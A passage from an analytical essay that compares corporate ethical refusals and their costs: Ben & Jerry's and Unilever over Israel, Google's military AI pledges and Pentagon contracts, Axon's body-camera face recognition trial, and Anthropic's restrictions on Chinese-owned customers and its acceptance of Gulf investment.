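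One investor, Nelson Peltz, had more direct influence. He met Unilever's chief executive to discuss the matter in September 2021, before his fund Trian had bought any of the shares that would make it a large shareholder. He later took part in the discussions that led to a settlement, according to a rabbi quoted by The Jakarta Post (2022). Peltz was about to join Unilever's board when the company announced the settlement.

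In June 2022 Unilever sold Ben & Jerry's Israeli business to Avi Zinger, whose company already made and sold the ice cream there under licence. Two months earlier, while defending a lawsuit over the end of that licence, Unilever had argued in court that forcing Ben & Jerry's to grant a licence would clearly harm it. Unilever said it had the right to make the sale because it was responsible for financial and operational decisions. It also said the deal resulted from extensive consultation, including with the Israeli government, so investor pressure may have been only part of the reason.

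Zinger could sell throughout Israel and the West Bank under the brand's Hebrew and Arabic names. Fortune (2022) reported that Unilever said the product was "no different". Ben & Jerry's says on its website that it has no economic interest in the new business. The refusal therefore survived only in that Ben & Jerry's gave up the income, since the ice cream stayed on sale.

The board voted 5–2 to sue, with Unilever's two appointees against. In August 2022, a federal judge declined to block the arrangement because the harm the board alleged was "too speculative", Food Dive reported. The two sides settled later that year.

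### The independent directors leave

In 2024 Ben & Jerry's board sued Unilever again, accusing it of censoring the board's statements, including some about the war in Gaza. The board later alleged that Unilever had also suppressed planned criticism of President Trump and pushed out a chief executive who supported the brand's activism. Unilever denied censoring anyone and said the chief executive had resigned voluntarily. Greenfield quit in September 2025 after 47 years, saying the brand had lost its independence (Chapman, 2025, *Jerry of Ben & Jerry's quits*).

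That December, Unilever spun off its ice-cream brands as the Magnum Ice Cream Company and kept a 19.9% stake. Magnum removed Mittal the same month and introduced retroactive nine-year term limits. By late January, six of the eight directors had gone, and the two who remained had links to Magnum and Unilever, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026).

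Magnum argues that the directors had become ineligible and that it acted within its contractual rights. It also accuses Mittal of fostering a toxic culture and of steering about $350,000 from the Ben & Jerry's Foundation to a nonprofit she had founded. According to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026), Mittal is suing for defamation, and her lawyers call the accusations an attempt to intimidate her over her support for Palestinian rights. The courts have yet to decide, but if Magnum's account is right, some of the conflict was an ordinary dispute about how to run a board.

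The directors' legal position was weaker than it appeared from the merger agreement. In August 2026 Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of their ten claims and part of an eighth. He held that the agreement gave neither the independent directors nor the foundation a right to sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). They may still challenge the new eligibility rules. In the two claims that survived in full, they say that under the 2022 settlement Unilever owes $2.5 million for Ben & Jerry's and $2 million to support Palestinian almond farmers.

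Days later Ben & Jerry's announced three new independent directors and signalled that it would replace the foundation. *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch* (Wells-Spackman, 2026) reports that Cohen called the appointments improper and part of an effort to undermine the social mission, while a company spokesperson said they followed the merger agreement. The new directors have backgrounds in civil rights, economic equity and free speech, according to *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission* (Mirza, 2026), so Magnum has hardly filled the board with opponents of activism.

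The brand also still campaigns on divisive subjects. In September 2026 it published *Act Now to Protect Students*, a call to keep federal immigration agents away from schools, and in November it published *Take Action to Support Trans Rights*. This counts against Cohen's charge that Magnum is destroying the brand's character. But the company loses no sales by publishing such petitions, and they may please its customers, so they don't show that Magnum would let the board refuse to sell in a market.

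### Who could reverse the decision

CVS gave up $2 billion a year and kept to its decision, while Unilever, which was much richer than Ben & Jerry's would have been on its own, reversed a refusal that involved far less business. Money doesn't explain the difference. At CVS, the chief executive and directors who made the decision also ran the stores, and no parent company could overrule them. The Ben & Jerry's board relied on a promise from Unilever, its sole shareholder.

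The two cases are hard to compare because CVS won a president's praise, while Ben & Jerry's faced laws in 33 states. CVS's directors might have given way too under that kind of pressure. Ben & Jerry's own history is better evidence. Unilever was about as rich in June 2022 as it had been in July 2021, and Ben & Jerry's board had not changed its mind, but Unilever was no longer willing to go along with the refusal.

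Most studies of slack measure how much money a company has, but not who can decide to forgo it. The Ben & Jerry's board bore little of the cost of its refusal, since the pension funds were selling shares in the company's owner, Unilever. That made it easier for the board to refuse, and it gave Unilever a reason to undo the refusal. Founders who together control most shareholder votes are in a stronger position than directors who have only a contractual promise. Anthropic's co-founders have that control on most matters, according to the company's prospectus, though a separate trust can generally choose most of the board.

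An independent Ben & Jerry's could have kept its refusal in place, but it would still have needed money. With operating income like the $13.5 million it made in 1999, it would have had much less to draw on if the states and their allies had targeted it directly. It would also have had public shareholders again, and Page and Katz (2012) describe how commentators came to treat the 2000 sale as a warning about trying to keep a social mission in a listed company.

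## Google and military AI, 2018 to 2026

Google was in a much stronger financial position than an independent Ben & Jerry's. Its parent company, Alphabet, ended 2018 with $109 billion in cash and securities it could readily sell, and its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, held a majority of shareholder votes. That year Google gave up one Pentagon contract, declined to bid for another and promised not to build AI for weapons. Google withdrew the promise in February 2025, when Alphabet's profit was more than three times its 2018 level. In April 2026 it agreed to let the US military use its models for classified work.

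### Project Maven

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme for analysing video from military drones. According to The Intercept (2019), Google's software labelled buildings and other objects in the footage so that Air Force analysts could pick out targets. The software could also track some objects, but it did not aim or fire weapons.

Google signed up in September 2017 through a contractor, ECS Federal, and kept its part secret until journalists revealed it in March 2018. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, then told employees the contract was worth "only" $9 million. But in internal emails published in The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018), a member of the defence sales team put Google's initial share at $15 million over 18 months and expected spending to reach $250 million a year. She also wrote that the Pentagon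 was speeding up a security certification for Google's cloud, which she called "priceless".

More than 3,000 employees had signed a petition by April, according to Fortune (2018). They asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to cancel the project and promise that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. About 4,000 employees, between 4% and 5% of Alphabet's staff, eventually signed, and about a dozen people resigned. On 1 June Greene told employees that Google would let the contract lapse in March 2019. Wakabayashi and Shane (2018) reported in *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees* that Google hoped to head off a rebellion.

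Google kept some ties to Maven, telling staff in 2019 that the company taking over the work would run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud service. Google's refusal also did not slow Maven for long. Palantir, a data analysis company with many military customers, took over the work, which has since grown into a $13 billion programme, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*.

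### The AI Principles and the JEDI bid

Six days after Greene's announcement, Google published its AI Principles, which listed applications it would not pursue. These included weapons and other technologies whose main purpose was to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people", and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Google said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

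This was a real commitment, but Google alone would decide what it meant. Software that labels objects in drone footage doesn't injure anyone by itself, and people could disagree about whether it directly facilitates injury. Google said in the same announcement that it was willing to adapt its approach over time.

In October 2018 Google dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure contract, under which one company would run much of the Pentagon's cloud computing. The contract was worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Fox Business' *Google pulls out of race for billion dollar Pentagon defense contract* quotes Google's two reasons: it could not be sure the work would fit its AI Principles, and parts of the contract went beyond its existing government certifications. Fortune reported that Google had also wanted the Pentagon to divide the work among several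 suppliers.

The second reason makes JEDI a doubtful example of an ethical refusal, because Google may have given up a contract it could not win. Amazon and Microsoft were ahead of it in selling cloud services to the government. Aileen Black, a Google executive, said the company was "heavily pursuing" Pentagon contracts that allowed more than one cloud supplier, according to Edwards (2018).

### What the refusals cost

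Alphabet's revenue in 2018 was $136.8 billion. Maven's initial $15 million, spread over 18 months, was about 0.007% of that per year, and the hoped-for $250 million was 0.18%. If Google had won the JEDI contract and the Pentagon had spent the full $10 billion, JEDI would have brought in about 0.7% a year. Alphabet took in $10 billion every four weeks. If Google had a one-in-ten chance of winning, which is only a guess, it gave up about $100 million a year in expected revenue, before subtracting the cost of doing the work.

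There was little sign of retaliation either. In December 2022, the Pentagon gave Google a share of the $9 billion contract that replaced JEDI. But Turner (2026), in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, quotes a March 2026 New York Times report that some Pentagon officials were still reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped the Maven contract eight years earlier.

Google refused in 2018 even though it was not a dominant cloud supplier. This is weak evidence against the claim that only a dominant company can afford to refuse, because the sums were so small for Alphabet.

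### Google drops the pledge

On 4 February 2025, Google replaced its AI principles with a shorter set that left out the list of applications it would not pursue. Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, co-wrote the announcement.

Google's *Responsible AI* gives several reasons for the change. AI had become a general-purpose technology with billions of users, and governments and international bodies had published their own frameworks. There was also a global competition for leadership in AI. Google thought democracies should lead, and that like-minded companies and governments should work together to support national security. It promised to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and to judge whether the benefits of each piece of work substantially outweighed its risks.

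Google had published a list of what it would turn down, but under the new principles it decides case by case. Hassabis's later statement that "nothing's changed about our principles", reported by Transformer, a publication about AI, is hard to reconcile with deleting the list.

Alphabet's annual reports give the following figures for the year of the pledge and the last full year before Google withdrew it.

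| Billions of dollars | 2018 | 2024 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Revenue | 136.8 | 350.0 |
| Net profit | 30.7 | 100.1 |
| Capital spending | 25.1 | 52.5 |
| Share buybacks | 9.1 | 62.2 |
| Cash and marketable securities at year end | 109.1 | 95.7 |

Alphabet's cash had fallen slightly and its capital spending had doubled. On the day Google changed its principles, Alphabet also said it expected to spend about $75 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2025. Even so, it is hard to argue that the company had less money to spare than before, because it spent more than six times the maximum value of JEDI on share buybacks in a single year and could have stopped them at any time.

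### What Google has agreed with the Pentagon since

Five months after the revision, the Pentagon signed contracts with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes contract papers in which the companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to intelligence and "warfighting". Even the full $200 million would be less than 0.06% of Alphabet's 2024 revenue.

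In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, an AI service for its staff, using Google's Gemini models. In March 2026 Google supplied AI agents for the department's three million people to use on unclassified systems, according to The Next Web. On 27 April it signed a contract amendment extending the work to classified systems, as a Google spokesperson confirmed in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026).

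The amendment lets the Pentagon use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose". It includes a statement that the system should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control. But Tom's Hardware reported that Google has no right to veto lawful operational decisions and must help change its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

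*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) cites legal experts who said that the statement about surveillance and weapons does not bind the Pentagon. One of them, Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, thought Google's terms gave the government more freedom than OpenAI's, but cautioned that OpenAI had published only part of its contract.

Google was also easy to replace. On 1 May the Pentagon, which now calls itself the War Department, announced classified agreements with eight companies. The department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* states that the department wants to avoid depending on any one AI supplier. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by the end of August the department had added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok to its AI portal, GenAI.mil, alongside Gemini.

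Google still turns down some military work. In February 2026 it left a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop technology for controlling swarms of drones by voice. It told the government that it lacked the resources, but internal records seen by Bloomberg showed that the withdrawal followed an ethics review. Because Google gave no moral reason in public, this was not an ethical refusal in the strict sense, and outsiders can't easily hold the company to it. The withdrawal still suggests that Google's case-by-case reviews can stop a project that is plainly about weapons.

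### Why staff had less influence the second time

On the day Google signed the classified agreement, more than 600 employees asked Pichai to reject it. They included over 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). The letter soon had about 1,000 signatures, but that was only about 0.5% of Alphabet's workforce, which had roughly doubled since 2018.

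Laura Nolan, who had resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had weakened tech workers' bargaining power. She also said Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists that employees once used to organise. A DeepMind researcher said many colleagues did not know about the agreement, because Google had never clearly announced it internally.

A few senior researchers may have had more influence than all the signatories together. Alex Turner, then a research scientist at DeepMind, thought Google could tolerate losing 100 ordinary engineers but not its chief scientist, Jeff Dean. He gathered about 250 signatures asking Dean to oppose a deal and wrote a 25-page proposal for binding limits and independent review. Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon, but Turner saw no sign that Dean had threatened to leave. Hassabis asked policy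 staff to evaluate the proposal, but they never gave Turner an answer.

Turner resigned, and a Google director followed in June (Collins, 2026, *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*). In October, research engineer Sofia Liguori told Biddle that she could not stay at a company that was going to help kill people (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). Andreas Kirsch, another researcher, also left that month and said Google seemed to know little about how the Pentagon used its AI. Google replied that it reviews such contracts under its AI Principles and has policies against retaliation (王, 2026, *我为自己的工作感到羞耻*, a Chinese account of the BBC's interviews).

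Dean left in August to found a company, but no public evidence connects his departure with the Pentagon. Google was struggling to keep top researchers at the time, which should have given them considerable bargaining power. If staff pressure explains why Google refused in 2018 and not in 2026, the difference is probably that fewer employees applied it in 2026, and that the few Google most needed to keep did not threaten to leave.

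### Competition, politics and changed beliefs

Google was under more competitive pressure than in 2018. By August 2026, its Gemini 3.5 Pro model was months late, while OpenAI and Anthropic had released stronger models, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). But a contract worth at most $200 million could cover very little of the cost of catching up. Rivals' willingness to do the work probably mattered more, because it made a refusal by Google look futile. That is only a partial explanation, since Google gave up Maven even though Amazon had competed for it.

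Politics may explain more. Donald Trump returned to the presidency two weeks before Google changed its principles, and Google had much to lose from a hostile administration. In August 2024 a federal judge had ruled that Google illegally maintained a monopoly in online search, and the Justice Department wanted the court to make it sell its Chrome browser. Turner lists these antitrust cases among the pressures on Google. By the time of the classified agreement, the Pentagon had also labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused similar terms. No public document shows that fear of the government decided the matter, and Google has never said that it did.

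If that fear did play a part, it weakens the argument that a company should seek dominance in order to act on principle. Dominance in search made Alphabet rich enough to turn down almost any contract, but it also gave the government grounds for a legal case that could hurt the company far more than cancelling a few contracts would.

Google's leaders may have changed their minds about national security. Hassabis had once worried about the use of DeepMind's technology in war. Claw Times, citing another outlet's account of a recording, reported that he told a staff meeting in January 2026 that it was "incumbent on us to work with democratically elected governments". Russia's invasion of Ukraine and China's progress in AI had moved many people's views in the same direction. Such a change would explain the end of the weapons pledge better than the end of the surveillance pledge, because Google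 could have helped defend democracies while keeping its promise not to support surveillance that violates international norms.

### The case for dropping the pledge

A respectable argument supports Google's decision to supply military AI. Democracies need armed forces, and those forces will use AI whether or not Google supplies it. Better analysis of drone footage could help them avoid killing civilians. On this view, elected governments and courts should decide how a country defends itself, and a company that rejects all weapons work substitutes its own judgment for theirs while relying on their protection.

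The old wording was also a poor fit for Gemini. A ban on technology whose main purpose is to injure people makes sense for a targeting program, but a general-purpose model can summarise both supply reports and lists of targets. And Google had lost some of the Pentagon's trust through its 2018 refusal without keeping AI out of drone analysis.

Turner accepts part of this argument. His proposal would have allowed missile defence, for example, but ruled out autonomous targeting without human control. He objects that Google can't weigh the benefits of military work against its harms if it doesn't know what the military is doing with its models. A review could stop the drone contest because its purpose was obvious from the start. Under the classified agreement, Google may never learn of a use that the same reviewers would have rejected.

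That objection applies to the contract more than to the decision to drop the pledge. Google could have given up its blanket ban and still insisted on binding limits. The Pentagon might well have refused and turned to its other suppliers, in which case Google would have lost a contract that hardly mattered to its finances.

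## Police face recognition: Axon, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon

Axon, the American company that makes the Taser, is a much better test of how a dominant supplier behaves than Google, which has never dominated the market for military computing. In 2019 Axon promised not to sell face recognition on its police body cameras, but in December 2025 it began testing the technology on body cameras with police in Edmonton, Canada. IBM, Amazon and Microsoft, all far larger companies, restricted their own face recognition businesses in June 2020.

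### How dominant is Axon?

Several American local governments are suing Axon for monopolising the market, alleging that it has about 85% of US body-camera systems and 95% of long-range electric weapons such as the Taser. In *In re Axon VieVu Antitrust Litigation*, Judge Kirsch (2025) took these figures as true only to decide whether the case could go ahead, so they are not findings.

Axon's prices are stronger evidence of dominance. In May 2018 Axon bought VieVu, its closest competitor, which had bid $6.4 million for New York City's camera contract against Axon's $17 million. Axon's average price per camera rose from $169 in 2017 to $490 in 2022, while the number it sold also rose. Better cameras may explain some of the price increase, but nearly tripling the price while selling more is close to the textbook case of dominance. The plaintiffs also say that Axon's cameras work only with its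 own evidence software and that its contracts can last ten years or more, so a police force that dislikes Axon's terms can't easily leave.

Axon disputes this account. In its formal answer to a 2020 complaint by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Axon objected to the FTC's use of the term "BWC Systems" for the market. According to *In Re Axon VieVu Antitrust Litigation*, a page by the plaintiffs' lawyers at Cohen Milstein, the FTC dropped its case in 2023 because Axon's constitutional challenge had delayed it, but stood by its allegations. Foretek (2025) reported in *Axon Gets Cities' Antitrust Case Largely Tossed* that Kirsch later dismissed the Taser claims but let the body-camera monopoly claims continue.

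### "At this time"

Axon set up an ethics board of outside experts in April 2018. In a letter published by the digital rights group EFF (2018), a coalition of civil rights groups immediately told the board that real-time face recognition on body cameras was categorically unethical and that Axon must never offer it. Axon had a commercial reason to offer it. Cameras were getting cheaper, and face recognition could have helped the company sell software subscriptions, which bring in money every year, according to Michigan Public (2018).

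In June 2019 Axon's AI ethics board advised against using face recognition on body cameras because it found that the technology was not reliable enough and performed unequally across races and genders. The Policing Project, which staffed the board, writes in its *First Report of the Axon AI Ethics Board* that the board asked Axon not to develop face-matching products at all, and that Axon agreed.

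Axon's own public wording was narrower. Chief executive Rick Smith said the company would not be "commercializing face matching products on our body cameras at this time", as Complex reported. This ruled out sales but not research, and it applied only to face matching, which compares a face with photographs in a database. Government Technology's *Axon Decides Against Facial Recognition for Body Cameras* notes that the board treated face matching separately from detecting that a face is present, or finding the same face again later in a video.

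The board didn't ask for a permanent ban either. It had only begun to discuss whether face recognition on body cameras could ever be justified, according to the Policing Project's *Leading producer of police body cameras agrees to keep face recognition off*. So the refusal was conditional from the start, and only Axon had the power to decide when the conditions had been met.

Nobody has published a good estimate of what Axon gave up. It had no face-matching product on sale, so it gave up possible future business but no existing revenue. But it had little profit to spare, with net profit close to zero in 2019 on revenue of $531 million.

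### The Taser drone

The ethics board had influence for about three years. In June 2022, days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced it would develop a Taser-armed drone to stop mass shootings. Board members had "pleaded with the company to pull back", PBS reported. Nine of them resigned on 6 June. The Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) objected to the drones and to Axon's plan to surround schools and other possible targets with live-streaming cameras.

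Axon said it had paused the drone. Government Fleet's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022) put the board at 13 members, so more than two-thirds had resigned. The resignations evidently embarrassed Axon into pausing a project that the board's private advice had not stopped. But members can resign only once, and Axon remained interested in drones. It later bought a military drone maker, according to Reilly's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*.

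Axon now takes advice from an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, which it calls independent. But most of the people who had persuaded it to hold back on face recognition in 2019 no longer had a formal role when it reconsidered.

### The Edmonton trial

On 2 December 2025 Smith announced a trial with the Edmonton Police Service. He argued in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras* (Smith 2025) that face recognition had become much more accurate, that the rules for overseeing it were clearer, and that police still wanted it. He called the trial "early-stage field research", not a launch, and said Axon had continued laboratory research since 2019. Continuing that research is consistent with his 2019 wording, but harder to reconcile with an agreement not to develop face matching.

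Edmonton Police Service said in *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025) that up to 50 officers would take part in the trial. The watch list covered about 7,000 people: 6,341 whom police had flagged as violent, armed, likely to escape or otherwise high-risk, and 724 with serious criminal warrants. The officers did not see the matches. Trained reviewers checked them later, and police ran the trial only in daylight, according to Sentinel Colorado.

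Axon did not make the face recognition software and at first would not name the supplier. Records obtained by CBC News later showed that the supplier was Corsight AI, an Israeli company. Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial* reports that a fault stopped the matching for a week, and that the police asked for three more weeks in January. The police are expected to report on the trial before taking any further step.

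Alberta's privacy commissioner, Diane McLeod, says Edmonton police needed her approval before starting the trial, but they disagree (Biometric Update, *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial*). She received their privacy assessment on the day they announced the trial. In April 2026 she was still reviewing the project, while the civilian commission that oversees the police had no objection (Taproot Edmonton, *Headlines*, 2026).

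Axon's promise not to sell face matching on body cameras may therefore still hold in a narrow sense. In October Axon (2026) announced a new camera, the Body 5, with 25 times the AI processing power of earlier models. The Pro version can scan a driver's licence and check for warrants. Axon lists no face recognition feature in the announcement, but it promises room for future AI tools. Smith has also said that Axon will apply what it learns abroad to evaluations in the United States.

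### The three withdrawals of June 2020

IBM, Amazon and Microsoft acted within four days of one another, about two weeks after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd. Protests against racism in policing had made face recognition a political liability, and researchers had shown that several companies' systems made more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with white men.

| Company | Position in 2020 | Wording | Time limit |
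|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Minor seller of face recognition | It "no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software" | None |
| Amazon | Largest cloud company, with few known police customers for its Rekognition software | "one-year moratorium on police use" | One year; in 2021 Amazon extended it until further notice |
| Microsoft | Second-largest cloud company, with no US police departments buying its face recognition, by its own account | No sales to US police departments "until we have a national law in place, grounded in human rights" | Until Congress passes such a law |

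None of the three dominated the market for police face recognition, and none gave up much money. CNBC reported at the time that face recognition brought IBM no significant revenue. Amazon's best-known police customer, a sheriff's office in Oregon, paid about $7 a month for its searches, according to the Washington Post. Microsoft had no sales to US police departments to lose, but its president, Brad Smith, said in 2019 that it had refused to put face recognition in a California police agency's cars and body cameras because the software would have led officers to stop too many innocent women and minorities.

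All three promises appear to stand in 2026, because no company has announced an end to its own, but each left something out. IBM gave up only "general purpose" software, and in 2023 it won a British government contract worth about $70 million for a biometrics system that included face matching, which it said was consistent with its promise. Amazon's and Microsoft's promises concerned police departments. In January 2024 the US Justice Department disclosed an FBI project using Rekognition, and Amazon said the disclosure showed no breach of its moratorium.

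Microsoft's pledge has been the firmest of the three. In 2024 the company barred police forces everywhere from using its Azure OpenAI service for real-time face recognition on body cameras. Google, by contrast, deleted its pledge on surveillance the following year. Microsoft also tied its promise to an event outside its control that has not happened, so the company cannot declare the condition met on its own.

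### Who sold it to the police instead

Police barely noticed the 2020 withdrawals, because they had never relied on these companies. Their main suppliers were specialists such as Japan's NEC and France's Idemia. A newer supplier, Clearview AI, had built its database by copying billions of photographs from websites without permission. Canada's national police and other Canadian forces had used Clearview, according to Biometric Update's *Canadian cops contract Idemia facial recognition*.

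A police force can easily find another supplier. Edmonton, for example, already had a contract with NEC before the Axon trial. NEC's software searches a mugshot database that Edmonton shares with Calgary, and Edmonton Police Service's *Facial Recognition* says hundreds of police forces use the same software. Biometric Update reported that in July 2026 Ottawa was buying body cameras without face recognition from Axon and pursuing Idemia's system separately.

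The Marshall Project (2025) reports that Milwaukee police were considering giving a private company 2.5 million booking photographs in return for search licences worth only $24,000. It also describes Track, a Veritone tool that follows people by features such as body size and so avoids rules that apply only to faces.

Police mostly use these products to search for a match to a photograph after an incident. Axon's refusal probably had more effect on body cameras that recognise people as an officer meets them, because an outside supplier could not simply add the feature to Axon's cameras, and the next-largest camera maker, Motorola Solutions, was abstaining too. Edmonton's police said they were the first in the world to test Axon's version, more than six years after the 2019 promise.

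In May 2026, the video analysis company VIDIZMO offered police in Johnson City, Tennessee, a platform that could search footage from Axon cameras "by face, vehicle, or object", according to Bot Mutiny's *VIDIZMO Pitches Facial Recognition on Flock Camera Data* (2026). Although the platform would be searching recorded video, it would give police much of what Axon had declined to sell them.

### Dominance or good timing?

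Axon's dominance arguably gave it room to refuse. Its customers could not easily leave, so it could deny police forces the face recognition they wanted without losing them to a rival. It kept the feature out of ordinary use for years, and there is no sign that it lost a major customer as a result. In 2024 it beat Motorola to a contract with Canada's national police.

Motorola's behaviour counts against this. It told the Associated Press that it could put face recognition in its cameras but had "intentionally abstained" from using it to identify people proactively. As a distant second in the market, Motorola had more to gain than Axon from selling a feature its rival would not, but it also refused. Like Axon, it has not ruled out changing its position.

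Axon's history since 2019 also fits poorly with the dominance account. The company expects revenue of about $3.6 billion in 2026, nearly seven times the 2019 figure, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Axon Enterprise Q3 2026* (2026). In November it announced a $1.2 billion deal to become the exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to American and Canadian police, according to Roebuck's *Axon to become exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to police* (2026). If market power and money sustained the refusal, it should have become easier to keep.

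Smith's explanation fits better. He says the software improved, the rules became clearer and the public grew more accepting, citing a survey in which 74% of American adults thought face recognition could help solve crimes faster. In 2019 Axon would have been selling an unreliable product despite organised opposition, with a good chance of wrongful arrests and lawsuits. Refusing probably cost it little and may have saved it money. By 2025 the product was worth more, so refusing to sell it would have cost Axon more.

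This doesn't make Axon insincere. A company that says "not yet" because a technology is inaccurate ought to reconsider when the accuracy improves, and a small trial with human review is a cautious way to do that. But outsiders can't check whether it has improved enough. Axon admits that distance, lighting and camera angle still affect accuracy, and can affect it more for people with darker skin. Barry Friedman, a former chair of the ethics board, wants Axon to publish its test results and says that neither police forces nor their suppliers should make this decision alone.

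Axon's market share made its refusal more effective, though there is little evidence that it made Axon more willing to refuse. When IBM left the business, police could immediately buy the same technology elsewhere, but when Axon refused, most American officers continued to wear cameras without face recognition. Axon's share also means that if it decides to sell face recognition in the United States, the feature could reach most of the country's body cameras.

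## Anthropic, Chinese-owned customers and Gulf investors

On 2 September 2025 Anthropic announced that it had raised $13 billion, some of it from Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, despite the misgivings of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, about accepting such capital. Two days later it gave up revenue on stated moral grounds by barring majority Chinese-owned companies from using its Claude models. Anthropic did not dominate its market as Axon did or earn profits like Google's, so the sums involved were not trivial to it.

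### The ownership rule

Anthropic already refused to sell in China, and RTÉ lists Russia, North Korea and Iran among the other excluded countries. But Chinese companies kept using Claude, for instance through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere.

The new rule, set out in Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), covers any organisation whose ownership puts it under the control of a region where Anthropic doesn't sell, wherever the organisation operates. That includes any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies with headquarters in such a region. A Singapore firm that is 60% owned by a Beijing company can't use Claude, but one that is 30% owned can, unless the Beijing company controls it in some other way. The Financial Times thought the rule could affect ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies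 majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*.

Anthropic's main reason was that Chinese law can force companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever their employees want. Such companies might use Claude to build software that ended up serving the Chinese military. Anthropic also worried about distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, and about Chinese companies using its technology to compete with American and allied ones.

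The rule is hard to enforce. Anthropic admitted in its October 2026 prospectus that outsiders have got around its access controls, according to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026). In September 2025, the same month as the rule, Anthropic concluded that a Chinese state-backed hacking group had manipulated its programming tool, Claude Code, in attempts to break into about 30 organisations. Hackers like these don't disclose who backs them, so the rule probably affected ordinary businesses most.

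### What the rule cost

In February 2026, during his dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had chosen to forgo "several hundred million dollars in revenue" by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. He didn't specify the period, or whether the money would have come from existing or expected customers. He was also defending the company's patriotism, which gave him a reason to choose a high estimate.

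Even so, the sum was large for Anthropic. The company said when it announced the funding round that its run rate had passed $5 billion in August 2025. If "several hundred million" means $300 million to $700 million a year, the rule cost 6% to 14% of that run rate, and a higher share of the revenue Anthropic had actually earned. CVS gave up about 1.6% of its revenue when it stopped selling tobacco.

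The loss soon stopped mattering. Anthropic (2026) reported a run rate of $14 billion by February 2026, which at its pace of growth was rising by $500 million about every ten days. The company may also have sold the freed computing capacity to someone else. When it raised more money in May, it said one purpose was to expand computing capacity to meet growing demand for Claude (Anthropic, 2026).

Retaliation was not much of a threat either. The prospectus warns that Beijing might restrict American models, but Anthropic had already given up the Chinese market. By Zhou's account, the prospectus treats lost access to Chinese customers mainly as something governments might impose, for example through new American rules against serving customers linked to China. None of the seven main disclosures Zhou lists states how much revenue Anthropic had already given up. The sum was probably too small to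 interest investors, compared with the $16.3 billion Anthropic took in during the first half of 2026.

Compared with Google's refusals, this is better evidence that a company can give up significant revenue without dominating its market. But it is not the costly refusal that the strict claim is about, because the customers Anthropic turned away had little power to hurt the company.

### The Gulf memo

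Anthropic was once wary of Gulf money. In 2024 it turned down Saudi investment, citing national security, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*. A UAE firm bought Anthropic shares that year, but from the bankrupt crypto exchange FTX, which received the proceeds. The same year, Amodei argued in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that democracies must set the terms on which powerful AI arrives, partly to keep authoritarian governments from overpowering them.

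In July 2025 Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, told staff in a Slack message obtained by WIRED that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* quotes him as saying that the Middle East had "easily $100B or more" to invest, and that without access to that money Anthropic would find it "substantially harder to stay on the frontier". He was warning that Anthropic might fall behind, not that it would go out of business.

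Amodei admitted that the investments would "enrich dictators". According to The American Bazaar, he wrote, "I really wish we weren't in this position, but we are." To limit the harm, he wanted any investment to be "narrowly scoped" and "purely financial".

His best-known line was that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" is a difficult principle to run a business on. That is true, particularly for a company that plans to sell shares to the public and can't choose who buys them. But Anthropic was abandoning a much less strict principle, which was to turn down money from a few governments. That is not difficult in the same way, and Anthropic had done it the year before. Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* took the memo as a sign that AI companies known for their ethics were giving up their ethical goals to pay for infrastructure.

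### Which funds invested

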